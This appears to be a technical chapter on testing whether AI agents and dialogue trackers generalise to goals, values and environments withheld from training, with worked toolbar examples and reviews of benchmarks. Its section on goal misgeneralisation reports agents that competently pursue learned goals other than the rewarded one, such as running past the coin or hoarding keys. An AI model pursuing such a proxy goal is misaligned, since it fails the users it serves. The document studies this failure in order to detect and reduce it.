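Some values are so common that a tracker can do well by guessing them. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cambridge was the destination in about half of the train conversations, although there were 13 possible destinations. Of 10,358 entries about hotel internet, 10,023 were "yes", so a tracker that always answered "yes" would be right about 97% of the time. When one user mentioned only a day of travel, a tracker called SimpleTOD added Cambridge as the destination. Such guesses can go unnoticed in the ordinary test because its conversations have the same skew.

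To expose the problem, Qian and colleagues made a second test set by replacing names and other values with ones that never occur in training. They took the new values from similar types of entry in another dialogue collection, so "bridge guest house" became "best western of long beach". The conversations otherwise stayed the same. For DST-BART, the best of their three trackers, joint goal accuracy (the share of turns at which every entry is correct) fell from 56.0% on the original test set to 27.0% on the new one. In one example, the user agreed to stay at "hotel kings cross" and the tracker recorded "a and b guest house", a name that appears nowhere in the conversation.

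Memorised names probably explain much of the 29-point drop, but perhaps not all of it. The result covers a single tracker. The answer key for that same example also requires an attraction, "saint johns college", that the conversation never mentions, so even a perfect tracker would fail that turn. If the replacement process left many such errors, the true drop is smaller. Current language models may also copy unfamiliar names more reliably than a tracker from 2021. Still, the replacement test revealed a weakness that the ordinary test did not.

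### Different policies with the same score

A same-distribution test can't distinguish between policies that behave identically on the training distribution. Let $H$ be the set of all interaction histories that can arise with goals from the developers' generator. If

$$\pi_1(a \mid h) = \pi_2(a \mid h) \quad \text{for every } h \in H,$$

then the two policies have the same expected return on every set of goals from that generator, and no number of withheld goals will separate them. In the drawing program, suppose that every generated poster starts with a rectangle. One toolbar offers text tools after a rectangle, and another offers them after the user's first action, whatever it is. They are indistinguishable until somebody starts a poster with a photograph.

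Something other than their scores must therefore determine which of such policies training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on randomly withheld data. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so data from those weeks determine only that difference.

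Take two invented cases. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 10/3$, early growth is 0.2 per day. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$, it is also 0.2 per day. But the share of the population infected at the peak is roughly

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is 9% in the first case and 48% in the second. More observations from the early weeks would fit both forecasts equally well, even if the forecasters had withheld them at random.

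Large neural networks show the same ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary withheld photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pretraining a larger model on a much larger image collection raised accuracy, but the standard deviation was still 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on very low-contrast ones.

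This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found across thousands of models. Those lines predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its ordinary accuracy. The 50 copies have practically equal ordinary accuracies, so a line gives practically the same prediction for all of them. Among the copies, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the ordinary score and the score on altered photographs.

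Underspecification differs from a direct conflict between the training data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of such a conflict, in which a classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they suspect. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, so a classifier must use them to get the best possible score on such data, and retraining won't help. With an underspecified procedure, a good policy may score as well as a bad one, and the random seed can decide which one the developers get. They can check for this with little extra work by training several copies of the toolbar and comparing them on a shifted test. If the copies agree on withheld posters but disagree on animations, the posters have not determined how the toolbar handles animations.

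### The agent's own learned goal

Outside training, some policies stop working, while others still act competently but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this second failure goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here means the outcome that the agent's behaviour appears to pursue, not the user's goal, and it can differ from the outcome the developers rewarded. The developers of an interaction agent reward it for helping with whatever the user wants, but it might instead learn the goal of finishing something that resembles a training poster.

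Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the agent reliably gets there. Testing it on new levels from the same generator would reveal no problem, because running to the right-hand end always gets the coin in those levels too.

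Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random reachable place. The agent was still skilled at the game and dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because getting the coin was not the goal it had learned.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. An agent that had learned to reach the wall should stop there, but in all 114 cases in which this agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. "Move right" therefore describes its learned goal better than "reach the wall".

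Finally, they placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and reports that the agent could then find coins anywhere. The original training levels already varied greatly in layout, but the coin was always at the end. Similarly, a toolbar trained on 10,000 varied posters can't learn from them that some users want no text if every poster has a title.

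The remedy is not always this easy. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, then widened the area in which it could appear. The agents continued to rely on location until the area was quite large. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, including many they had no use for. A booking assistant trained only on vague requests could plausibly go wrong in the same way. It might learn to ask questions for their own sake and keep asking users who have already given every detail.

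Any behaviour fits some description of a goal, so claims about an agent's goal need care. Langosco and colleagues give a formal test, in which $\tau$ is the record of what an agent did. They compute the probability of $\tau$ averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and averaged over fixed policies that pursue none, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, the probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for a policy that travelled to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so diagnosing goal misgeneralisation in a toolbar or an assistant will depend on experiments like the permeable wall.

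An agent's learned goal can also depend on what it trained on earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some had a single target, such as a red cross, and others had one target followed by another. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had trained on. They fitted a score to each object so that

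$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. The choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required the agents to choose between these objects. Features of the first target kept some of their influence after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

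The mazes are a toy setting by design, and the agents can see the objects, so the experiment doesn't involve inferring what a user wants. It does suggest that behaviour on unfamiliar goals is often orderly and might be predictable from an agent's training history. But it is hard to know which features will matter. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, but in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

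### Success against distance from training

Developers can check how much an agent relies on close relatives of the withheld goals by plotting its success against each goal's distance from training. If a goal is a list of attributes, a simple measure is the number of attributes that differ from the nearest training goal:

$$d(g) = \min_{g' \in C_{\text{train}}} \left|\{\, i : g_i \neq g'_i \,\}\right|.$$

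If success is high at distance one and falls steeply at distance two, the agent depends on near matches. A toolbar that assumed each user wanted the training character most similar to her actual goal would get four of the five attributes right at distance one and three at distance two.

For the 243-character toolbar with 121 training goals, nearly every withheld character is at distance one. With 24 training goals, about 144 of the 219 withheld characters are at distance one, about 75 are at distance two, and on average fewer than one is further away. Random splits rarely produce distant goals unless the training set is tiny, so developers who want them have to withhold them on purpose.

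Li and colleagues built something close to such a plot for dialogue state trackers, although they didn't use a numerical distance. They generated new user turns for MultiWOZ conversations, using unfamiliar values and less common combinations of details. Changing only the wording lowered the three trackers' accuracy by at most 2 points. Substituting values that occurred in the original test set but not in training lowered it by up to 11.8 points, and taking the values from outside MultiWOZ lowered it by about 10 more. Accuracy fell further as the combinations became rarer. In the hardest condition, the accuracy of one tracker, TRADE, fell from 49.4% to 18.6%, not far above the 13.8% it would have scored by failing every altered turn.

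Human judges decided that 96% of a sample of the new turns with rare combinations expressed the intended goal correctly, compared with 85% of the original turns, so the new turns were not simply defective. Another tracker, TripPy, dropped from 61.3% to 35.5% in the hardest condition but recovered to 56.2% after training on similar conversations with different values. Most of its loss therefore came from its original training data.

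The plot needs a sensible measure of distance. Counting the attributes that differ gives a change of shoe colour the same weight as a change of dance, and a free-form request such as "make it look more cheerful" has no obvious list of attributes. More distant goals may also be harder for other reasons, such as length. For agents built on pretrained language models, the measured distance is only an upper bound, because the pretraining text may contain a closer match that the developers never saw.

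### Comparison with a policy that ignores the user

Developers can also check how much of an agent's success depends on evidence about the user's goal. They compare it with a policy that ignores this evidence, on the same withheld goals:

$$\Delta = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi_{\text{blind}}, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the agent's score is no evidence that it inferred anything about what the user wanted. The tracker that always answers "yes" for hotel internet is such a blind policy, and a real tracker with 97% accuracy on that entry would have a $\Delta$ of about zero.

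Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline in CoinRun. An agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes touches the coin by accident, so they calculated how often this would happen if the agent couldn't see the coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin had some small effect on its behaviour. That effect would have been easy to overlook in videos of the agent running past the coin.

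The cleanest blind policy for an interaction agent is a second copy trained without any record of the user's actions. Giving the trained agent clicks from another user's episode is quicker, but the agent may then fail because the clicks don't match the screen, which would exaggerate $\Delta$.

A large $\Delta$ still doesn't show that the agent infers unfamiliar goals. Suppose a user of the game-character toolbar has one attribute left to change, and users edit attributes in no fixed order. A blind toolbar, whose only input is the current character, has ten possible items for its three slots, so it shows the right one 30% of the time. A toolbar that crosses off finished attributes shows it every time. The 70-point difference comes entirely from a rule that requires no knowledge of users' tastes. Writing that rule by hand would therefore provide a useful second baseline. If the trained agent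 does no better than this baseline on withheld characters, crossing off finished attributes is enough to explain its score.

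## Withholding combinations, values and longer goals

If developers withhold a random half of the 243 game characters, nearly every withheld character closely resembles one in training. For a harder test, they have to choose the withheld goals by a rule. The designs below change only the goals and keep the interface fixed, with the same items, three slots and kind of user.

### Four splits of one toolbar

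Kirk and colleagues rank such rules by how hard they expect them to be, based on reasoning rather than measurement. They separate ordered scales, such as the number of elements in a poster, from plain categories, such as backpack colours. Interpolation on an ordered scale should be easiest, because the agent has trained on values on both sides of the test value. New combinations of familiar categories should come next, then values beyond the trained range of an ordered scale. A category that never occurred in training should be hardest.

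All four rules can be applied to the game-character toolbar. Suppose that every episode starts from the same character, who has neither blue shoes nor a pink backpack. The number of attributes the user has to change is then an ordered scale from zero to five, and the number of goals that need exactly $k$ changes is

$$\binom{5}{k} 2^k = 1,\ 10,\ 40,\ 80,\ 80,\ 32 \quad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, 5.$$

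| Withheld goals | Type of split | Left for training | Withheld | A pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three changes | interpolation | 163 | 80 | a separate routine for each number of changes |
| Blue shoes with a pink backpack | new combination | 216 | 27 | reliance on having seen every pair |
| Four or five changes | extrapolation | 131 | 112 | a routine that works only for up to three changes |
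| Any pink backpack | new category | 162 | 81 | reliance on having seen users want every item |

For example, a toolbar might offer an item only if that item appeared in training with each item the user has already chosen. It could do well on a random split, because a random half of the characters almost certainly contains every pair. It would fail when the developers withhold a pair from training.

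The hand-written rule that crosses off finished attributes would pass all four tests, so passing them is evidence that the agent has learned something about as general as that rule. As with a random split, passing gives no evidence that the agent can work out a user's taste.

Longer goals can also be easier by some measures. Suppose the user decides what to change next before looking at the toolbar, and the toolbar fills its slots at random with items it hasn't ruled out. It has ten items to choose from, then eight, six, four and two. It shows the right item 39% of the time on goals with three changes and 58.5% of the time on goals with five, because few candidates remain in the last steps. A toolbar could therefore score higher on the withheld goals than on the training goals without being skilled at long tasks. This is one reason to separate difficulty from novelty in such results.

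A test's difficulty also depends on what remains in training. Kirk and colleagues expect a test to be harder when more factors are new at once, and easier when training covers a wider range. A toolbar trained on goals with one, two and three changes is better prepared for goals with four than a toolbar trained only on goals with three. Extra episodes with the same goals help only up to a point, because they add little variety.

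These splits require control over the goals. If a poster generator takes only a random seed, its developers can't request every poster with more than five elements. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some details at random but let researchers set the important factors.

### How a withheld pair can mislead the agent

Withholding a pair changes how often its two items occur together in the training goals. In the full set, a third of the characters with blue shoes (27 of 81) have a pink backpack. After the developers remove those 27, none of the remaining 54 has one. Among characters with other shoes, the share is still a third. During training, the toolbar therefore does better if it replaces the pink backpack with something else as soon as the user picks blue shoes.

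The problem is clearest for an agent that infers goals by updating a belief. If its prior matches the training goals exactly, it gives every withheld character a probability of zero, which no sequence of clicks can raise. Such an agent would fail this test because it had learned its training distribution perfectly.

An agent may therefore fail on a withheld pair because it can't combine familiar values, or because it learned from its training goals that these two values don't go together. The user misses the button she needs in either case, but a few more training examples might be enough to fix the second problem. That problem is also less serious if real users rarely want the pair.

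The harm to the user is greatest early in the episode, when the toolbar has only three slots for many items. Once only the backpack is left to change, both remaining colours fit in the toolbar, so there is no benefit to hiding one.

Kirk and colleagues describe a more extreme case with two physical factors. In training, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. The test sets both to 0.5. The agent has seen each value before, but nothing in training shows that the two factors can vary independently. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues expect every form of generalisation to be harder.

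Developers can weaken the false lesson in several ways, each with a cost:

- They can return a few of the withheld goals to training. With three of the 27 back, about 5% of training characters with blue shoes have a pink backpack. The test then concerns a rare pair, not a new one.
- They can withhold a triple, such as blue shoes, a pink backpack and a red shirt. This removes only nine goals, and the share of pink backpacks among characters with blue shoes falls from a third to a quarter. But the pink backpack still never occurs with both blue shoes and a red shirt.
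- They can repeat the experiment with different pairs. This doesn't remove the false lesson, but it shows whether the result depends on one unlucky choice.

### How a withheld value can make failure certain

Withholding a value creates a problem with the way software represents items. A common method, one-hot coding, gives the network one input for each item. The toolbar would have 15 inputs, and the input for the pink backpack would be 1 when the character wears it and 0 otherwise. In ordinary gradient training, the change to the weight that connects input $j$ to unit $i$ in the first layer is proportional to

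$$\delta_i \, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the input and $\delta_i$ is the error signal at that unit. If no character wears a pink backpack during training, $x_j$ is always zero. Its weights never receive a learning signal, so they keep essentially the random values they started with. When a test user puts on a pink backpack, those weights affect everything the toolbar suggests afterwards. If the agent were told the goal, they would affect its behaviour from the first step.

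Training makes the toolbar less likely to offer the pink backpack, because offering it never helps a training user and often wastes a slot. The toolbar would then almost inevitably fail on this split. The failure would show the developers the effect of their choice of coding and training goals, but very little about whether a better-designed toolbar could handle new items.

The usual solution is to describe items by their features. If the inputs are "backpack" and "pink", and training includes other backpacks and pink shirts, the network has trained on both inputs. The pink backpack is then a new combination instead of a new value, which Kirk and colleagues place two steps lower in difficulty. The toolbar also has to use these descriptions when it scores the items it might offer, or the pink backpack will still have its own untrained or suppressed output. Text descriptions can also work if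 the agent uses a pretrained language model.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this approach in image recognition. If a model's internal representation has a linear structure, in which each feature contributes separately, two combinations per feature value are enough for perfect generalisation to the rest. Being able to read each feature off the representation isn't enough, because a rule that identifies "pink" correctly on shirts may still fail on backpacks. Describing items by features doesn't guarantee that a trained toolbar will have the linear structure this result requires.

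An agent can also make poor use of information it receives directly. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control simulated machines whose physical properties varied. On a four-legged robot, agents that received the mass of its torso as an extra input accumulated less reward over training than agents without it. Agents that learned to infer the relevant properties from recent movements did best. The study concerns physics, not user goals, but it is a reason to check how goals are encoded, using familiar values, before attributing a failure to unfamiliar ones.

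### SCAN: one set of commands, several splits

The best-known precedents come from research on language. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. The command states the goal in full, so the network doesn't have to infer anything about the user. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time, on several ways of splitting the commands into training and test sets.

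On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network translated 99.8% of the withheld commands correctly. With only 4% in training, accuracy was still about 93%. Lake and Baroni point out that even with 2% in training, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in the training set, either alone or as part of a longer command.

They then withheld combinations. Training included "jump" only on its own, but other verbs in all their combinations, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The test used "jump" in those same combinations. The best network got 1.2% of them right. When the withheld combinations involved "turn left" instead, the best network got 90.3% right.

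Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the other commands in training. Turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the networks were often trained on longer sequences that included it. The jumping action occurred only with the command "jump" by itself. As a result, the network's internal representation of "jump" was unlike those of the other training commands. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73, but no training command had a similarity above 0.15 to "jump".

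Lake and Baroni then added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the rest was 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They conclude that a lack of evidence about "jump" was not the whole problem, because a learner with a general rule for "twice" would not need so many examples. That seems right, but the steep rise also suggests that much of the original failure came from training data in which "jump" never appeared with other words.

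A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), is closer to withholding a pair of toolbar items. It tests new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words the network has already seen in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks don't learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. A report of a low score on new combinations should therefore describe how familiar each part was.

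Lake and Baroni's length split resembles the toolbar's split by number of changes. The networks trained on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. The best network reached 20.8% accuracy. Part of the difficulty was stopping at the right point. When the researchers forced that network to produce sequences of the correct length, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, but it still fell from about 96% on commands that need 24 actions to 23% on those that need 48. A toolbar trained on short goals could have the same two problems: it might act as if the user were finished after three changes, or its suggestions might get worse as the episode continues.

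### CFQ: familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

The toolbar's pair split has another weakness. All 27 withheld characters have blue shoes and a pink backpack, but each of these values occurs in only a quarter of the training characters. If the toolbar is slightly worse with blue shoes in general, its score will fall even if the pair itself causes no extra errors.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, developed a way to keep the parts alike while changing the combinations. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For two distributions with shares $p_k$ in training and $q_k$ in the test, they use the Chernoff coefficient to measure how much the two overlap:

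$$\text{overlap}_\alpha = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha} \, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Divergence is one minus this overlap. Atom divergence uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and compound divergence uses $\alpha = 0.1$.

The smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on whether a combination occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs. Suppose a combination makes up 10% of the test and 1% of training. It contributes about 0.08 to the overlap with $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 0.03 with $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with the 0.10 it would contribute if it also made up 10% of training. If it never occurs in training, it contributes nothing with either $\alpha$.

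Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to CFQ, a collection of 239,357 English questions that a system has to translate into database queries. The atoms are the rules that generated the questions, and the compounds are combinations of those rules. In their simplest illustration, training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test asks who produced Inception and whether Nolan directed Goldfinger. An algorithm builds the real splits by adding questions one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each to bring the two divergences close to their targets. The hardest splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

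Three neural networks scored 97.4% to 98.5% on random splits of CFQ but 14.9% to 18.9% on the hardest splits, although each training set had about 96,000 questions. Across splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. The most common error was leaving out part of the question. For example, a network asked about somebody who "executive produced and edited" three films ignored "executive produced". An interaction agent that drops one of a user's requests makes a similar mistake.

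The toolbar's pair split is unbalanced by the same measure. With item values as atoms, its atom divergence is 0.2, ten times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. The developers can reduce it to zero by withholding three pairs that match each shoe colour with a different backpack colour. This withholds 81 characters and leaves 162. If only pairs of values count as compounds, this split's compound divergence is 0.1, because it affects one of the ten pairs of attributes.

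But balancing the parts makes the false lesson more widespread, because the toolbar now learns to rule out one backpack colour for each shoe colour, not just for blue shoes. Matching the frequency of single values doesn't prevent an agent from learning that certain pairs never occur, so developers need to check for both uneven frequencies and missing pairs.

Keysers and colleagues also recommend choosing training settings on a random split. If developers tune the toolbar on some of the withheld combinations and test it on others from the same split, they have used information about the test. The toolbar may then score well only because its settings suit that kind of gap.

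### How pretrained language models changed the results

Later work raised the low scores on these splits. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a pretrained language model instructions and examples without training it further, and the model scored 99.7% on SCAN's length split (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

In their method, the model first splits a long command into shorter ones, guided by eight worked examples. It then translates the short commands in order, using 14 more examples and its own earlier answers. With the same translation examples but no splitting step, the same model scored only 16.2%. The researchers wrote the translation examples to cover the full meaning of SCAN's commands, and also showed the model how to divide a command. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model can apply such a procedure to longer commands,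 but weaker evidence that it would discover the procedure from short commands alone, which is what the length split originally tested.

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, extended the method to CFQ. For each question, their system selects examples that cover as many of its parts as possible from a pool of 1,000 training questions. They compare it with other systems on the three hardest splits:

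| System | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, a pretrained model with further training | 58.5% | 27.0% | 18.4% | 34.6% |
| T5-3B, a larger version | 65.0% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| LeAR, a specialised system | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Codex with selected examples and splitting | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

T5-base scored 40 points higher on one of the three splits than on another, even though all three have almost the same compound divergence. A developer who tested a toolbar on only one withheld pair could get a similarly unrepresentative result.

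Some of the improvement probably comes from pretraining. On 500 questions from the first split, Codex scored 80.8% with plain examples, 87.2% when the examples included intermediate steps, and 94.4% with the full method. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen test data in pretraining, but argue that the lower score with plain examples makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. This is a reasonable defence of the splitting step, which clearly helps. But 80.8% is already far above the 29% to 37% that Keysers and colleagues' networks scored on the same split, so much of what the model needed evidently came from pretraining.

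These models are now several generations old. For a current language-model agent, a split that withholds combinations of familiar English words may be close to a same-distribution test, because developers usually can't withhold anything from the pretraining text.

### From short tasks to longer ones

More recently, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play TextWorld, a text adventure in which the agent completes a quest over many steps by moving between rooms and handling objects. The agent receives the quest as text, so this tests carrying out stated goals, not inferring hidden ones.

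Their simplest games had two rooms, three objects and quests of four steps. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 17% of these games before reinforcement learning and 88% afterwards. The researchers then tested it on larger games and compared it with models trained directly on those games:

| Test games | Before training | Trained on the simplest games | Trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
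| Four times as many objects | 8% | 40% | 54% |
| Four times as many rooms | 7% | 51% | 68% |
| Four times as many of both | 3% | 27% | 51% |
| Twice as many of both, with eight-step quests | 1% | 12% | 59% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu describe this as substantial generalisation from simple to complex environments. The description fits games with more objects or more rooms, where training on the simplest games produced about 70% of the gain from direct training. It produced half the gain in games with more of both, and only about a fifth in games with eight-step quests.

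Quest length probably explains that last result. The games with eight-step quests had fewer rooms and objects than the games in the row above, and direct training worked slightly better on them. A model of this size could therefore learn them, but training on four-step quests prepared it poorly.

The training method also made a large difference. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained another copy on 60 demonstrations of correct play in the simplest games, which had four-step quests, followed by 400 episodes of reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 85% of the simplest games, compared with 88% for the copy trained by 5,000 episodes of reinforcement learning alone. But it succeeded in 59% of eight-step quests, compared with 12% for the other copy. Choosing by scores on four-step quests alone would therefore have slightly favored the copy that did much worse on longer quests.

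With demonstrations alone, success on eight-step quests was 53% after 60 demonstrations, 29% after 80 and 55% after 100. The dip has no obvious cause, so the results probably vary considerably between training runs. The gap between 12% and 59% is larger than that variation, but smaller differences between rows of the results are weak evidence of a real effect.

In programming, the same researchers sorted repair tasks by the number of tests a solution must pass. Training on the easiest tasks raised success on medium tasks from 2.8% to 7.6%, about the same as training on medium tasks. It raised success on the hardest tasks by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for training on the hardest tasks themselves. The pattern resembles the TextWorld result, but the evidence is weak because success rates were so low.

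In the household simulator ALFWorld, they trained an agent on four types of chore and tested it on another, picking up an object and placing it somewhere. It succeeded 82% of the time, while an agent trained only on picking and placing succeeded 63% of the time. The withheld chore's steps were largely familiar, because chores such as heating an object also involve picking things up and putting them down. It was therefore closer to a shorter version of the training tasks than to a new category, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the ranking in which new categories are hardest.

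## Withholding whole services, apps and environments

The combination and length splits did not change the toolbar's interface, but in practice a new kind of goal often comes with a new program. Suppose the developers of the drawing program want to add their toolbar to a video editor. They train it on posters and test it with users who want a title to fade in over a clip. The goal, command names, icons and screens are all new. If the toolbar fails, it may have misjudged what the user wanted or never learned which button adds a fade.

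Withholding whole services, apps or environments makes a success easier to interpret than a failure, whereas withholding goals at random does the opposite. A pass suggests that the agent can handle both the new goals and the new interface, but after a failure the developers have to guess the cause.

### Separating the goal from the interface

To find the cause, the developers can change the goal and the interface separately as well as together. The success rates in this example are invented:

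| | Original commands | Renamed and rearranged commands |
|---|---|---|
| Posters like those in training | 90% | 75% |
| A new kind of poster | 80% | 40% |

Let $s_{gi}$ be the success rate, where $g$ and $i$ are 1 if the goal or the interface is new and 0 otherwise. The total loss then splits into two parts:

$$s_{00} - s_{11} = (s_{00} - s_{10}) + (s_{10} - s_{11}).$$

This attributes 10 of the 50 lost points to the goal and 40 to the interface. If the developers change the interface first, they attribute 15 points to the interface and 35 to the goal. Either order is valid. New goals alone account for 10 lost points and new commands alone for 15, so the other 25 are lost only when both are new. Perhaps the toolbar can use familiar commands to work out an unfamiliar goal, or a familiar goal to work out unfamiliar commands, but can do neither when both are unfamiliar.

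Often one of the four tests is impossible. Nobody can ask for a fade in a program that makes only still posters. The developers can still change the interface one piece at a time, as Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GUI Exploration Lab*, did with an artificial set of screens. Each screen shows icons that lead to other screens, and the agent has to get from one named page to another. The agent is told its goal. Its training covered every single link between screens, but the researchers kept one of the five branches of the screen tree out of its training on longer routes. They then altered the icons. These are the scores on longer routes for an agent that they first trained on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on single steps:

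| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Routes from the training distribution | 97.1% |
| New routes, original icons | 52.3% |
| New routes, extra icons added | 23.6% |
| New routes, icons moved | 17.3% |
| New routes, new icon pictures | 7.4% |
| New routes, new icon names | 6.0% |

Scores fell by about 45 points on new routes, and by another 45 when the icon pictures were also new. A test that changed both at once would have shown only the total drop of 90 points. The study doesn't report results for familiar routes with new icons, so it shows the effect of new icons only on new routes.

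Some of the second loss may be unavoidable. The icons have arbitrary names and pictures, so an agent can't know where one leads until it has clicked it. The agent can't explore either, because this benchmark checks each click against a reference route. Accuracy on one-click tasks stayed between about 65% and 70% when the researchers changed the pictures, names or positions, perhaps because every screen kept its "home" and "back" buttons.

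### New rooms, same chores

ALFWorld, the household simulator, has a milder split. Its "unseen" games take place in rooms that the agent didn't train in, but the six types of chore and the text commands stay the same. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld to test a small language model they had trained with an extra penalty. The agent lost a fortieth of the reward for success whenever an action produced an observation that had already appeared in that episode. The researchers compared this agent with one they trained with GiGPO, another reinforcement-learning method. They also trained two agents for a shorter time, with settings that differed only in the penalty.

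| Agent | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| With the penalty | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Short training, no penalty | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Short training, with the penalty | 57.8% | 52.3% |

Dupty and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that their agent generalises markedly better, since its lead roughly doubles in new rooms. The evidence for the doubling is weak, because each figure comes from 128 episodes with one trained copy of the agent. The 95% margin on GiGPO's 6-point fall would be about 8.5 points even if all the episodes were independent, and the 128 episodes in new rooms include only 74 distinct games. The 12-point lead in new rooms is harder to explain by chance, but it comes from one trained copy of each method, so it may not hold for the methods in general.

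The shorter runs are more informative because they differ only in the penalty. It added 18.7 points in familiar rooms and 17.9 in new ones, so nearly all of its benefit carried over. The episode records suggest that this is because the agent with the penalty retraced its steps less, which doesn't depend on knowing a room's layout. In new rooms, 42.3% of its moves went to places it had already visited, compared with 68.7% for the agent without the penalty. It also found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8%. Again, there was only one run of each kind.

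New rooms therefore seem to be a small obstacle when the chores and commands are familiar.

### Services that come with a description

A booking assistant that has to work with a new hotel website meets new form fields as well as new requests. MultiWOZ, a collection of booking conversations, doesn't test for this, because every field in its test set also occurs in training. Google's 2019 Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset includes new fields in its test set. Each service has a schema, which lists in ordinary English what users can do with the service and what details it needs. The agent receives the schema as part of its input, so it can use the descriptions to handle a service it was not trained on.

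According to *Enhancing Performance on Seen and Unseen Dialogue Scenarios* (2023), the training set covers 26 services and the test set 21, of which 11 are absent from training. In the test set, 77% of turns involve at least one of those 11. *PyTOD* (2025) counts 90 distinct task sequences in the test conversations, 85.6% of which include a task from an unseen service, and reports accuracy separately for seen and unseen services.

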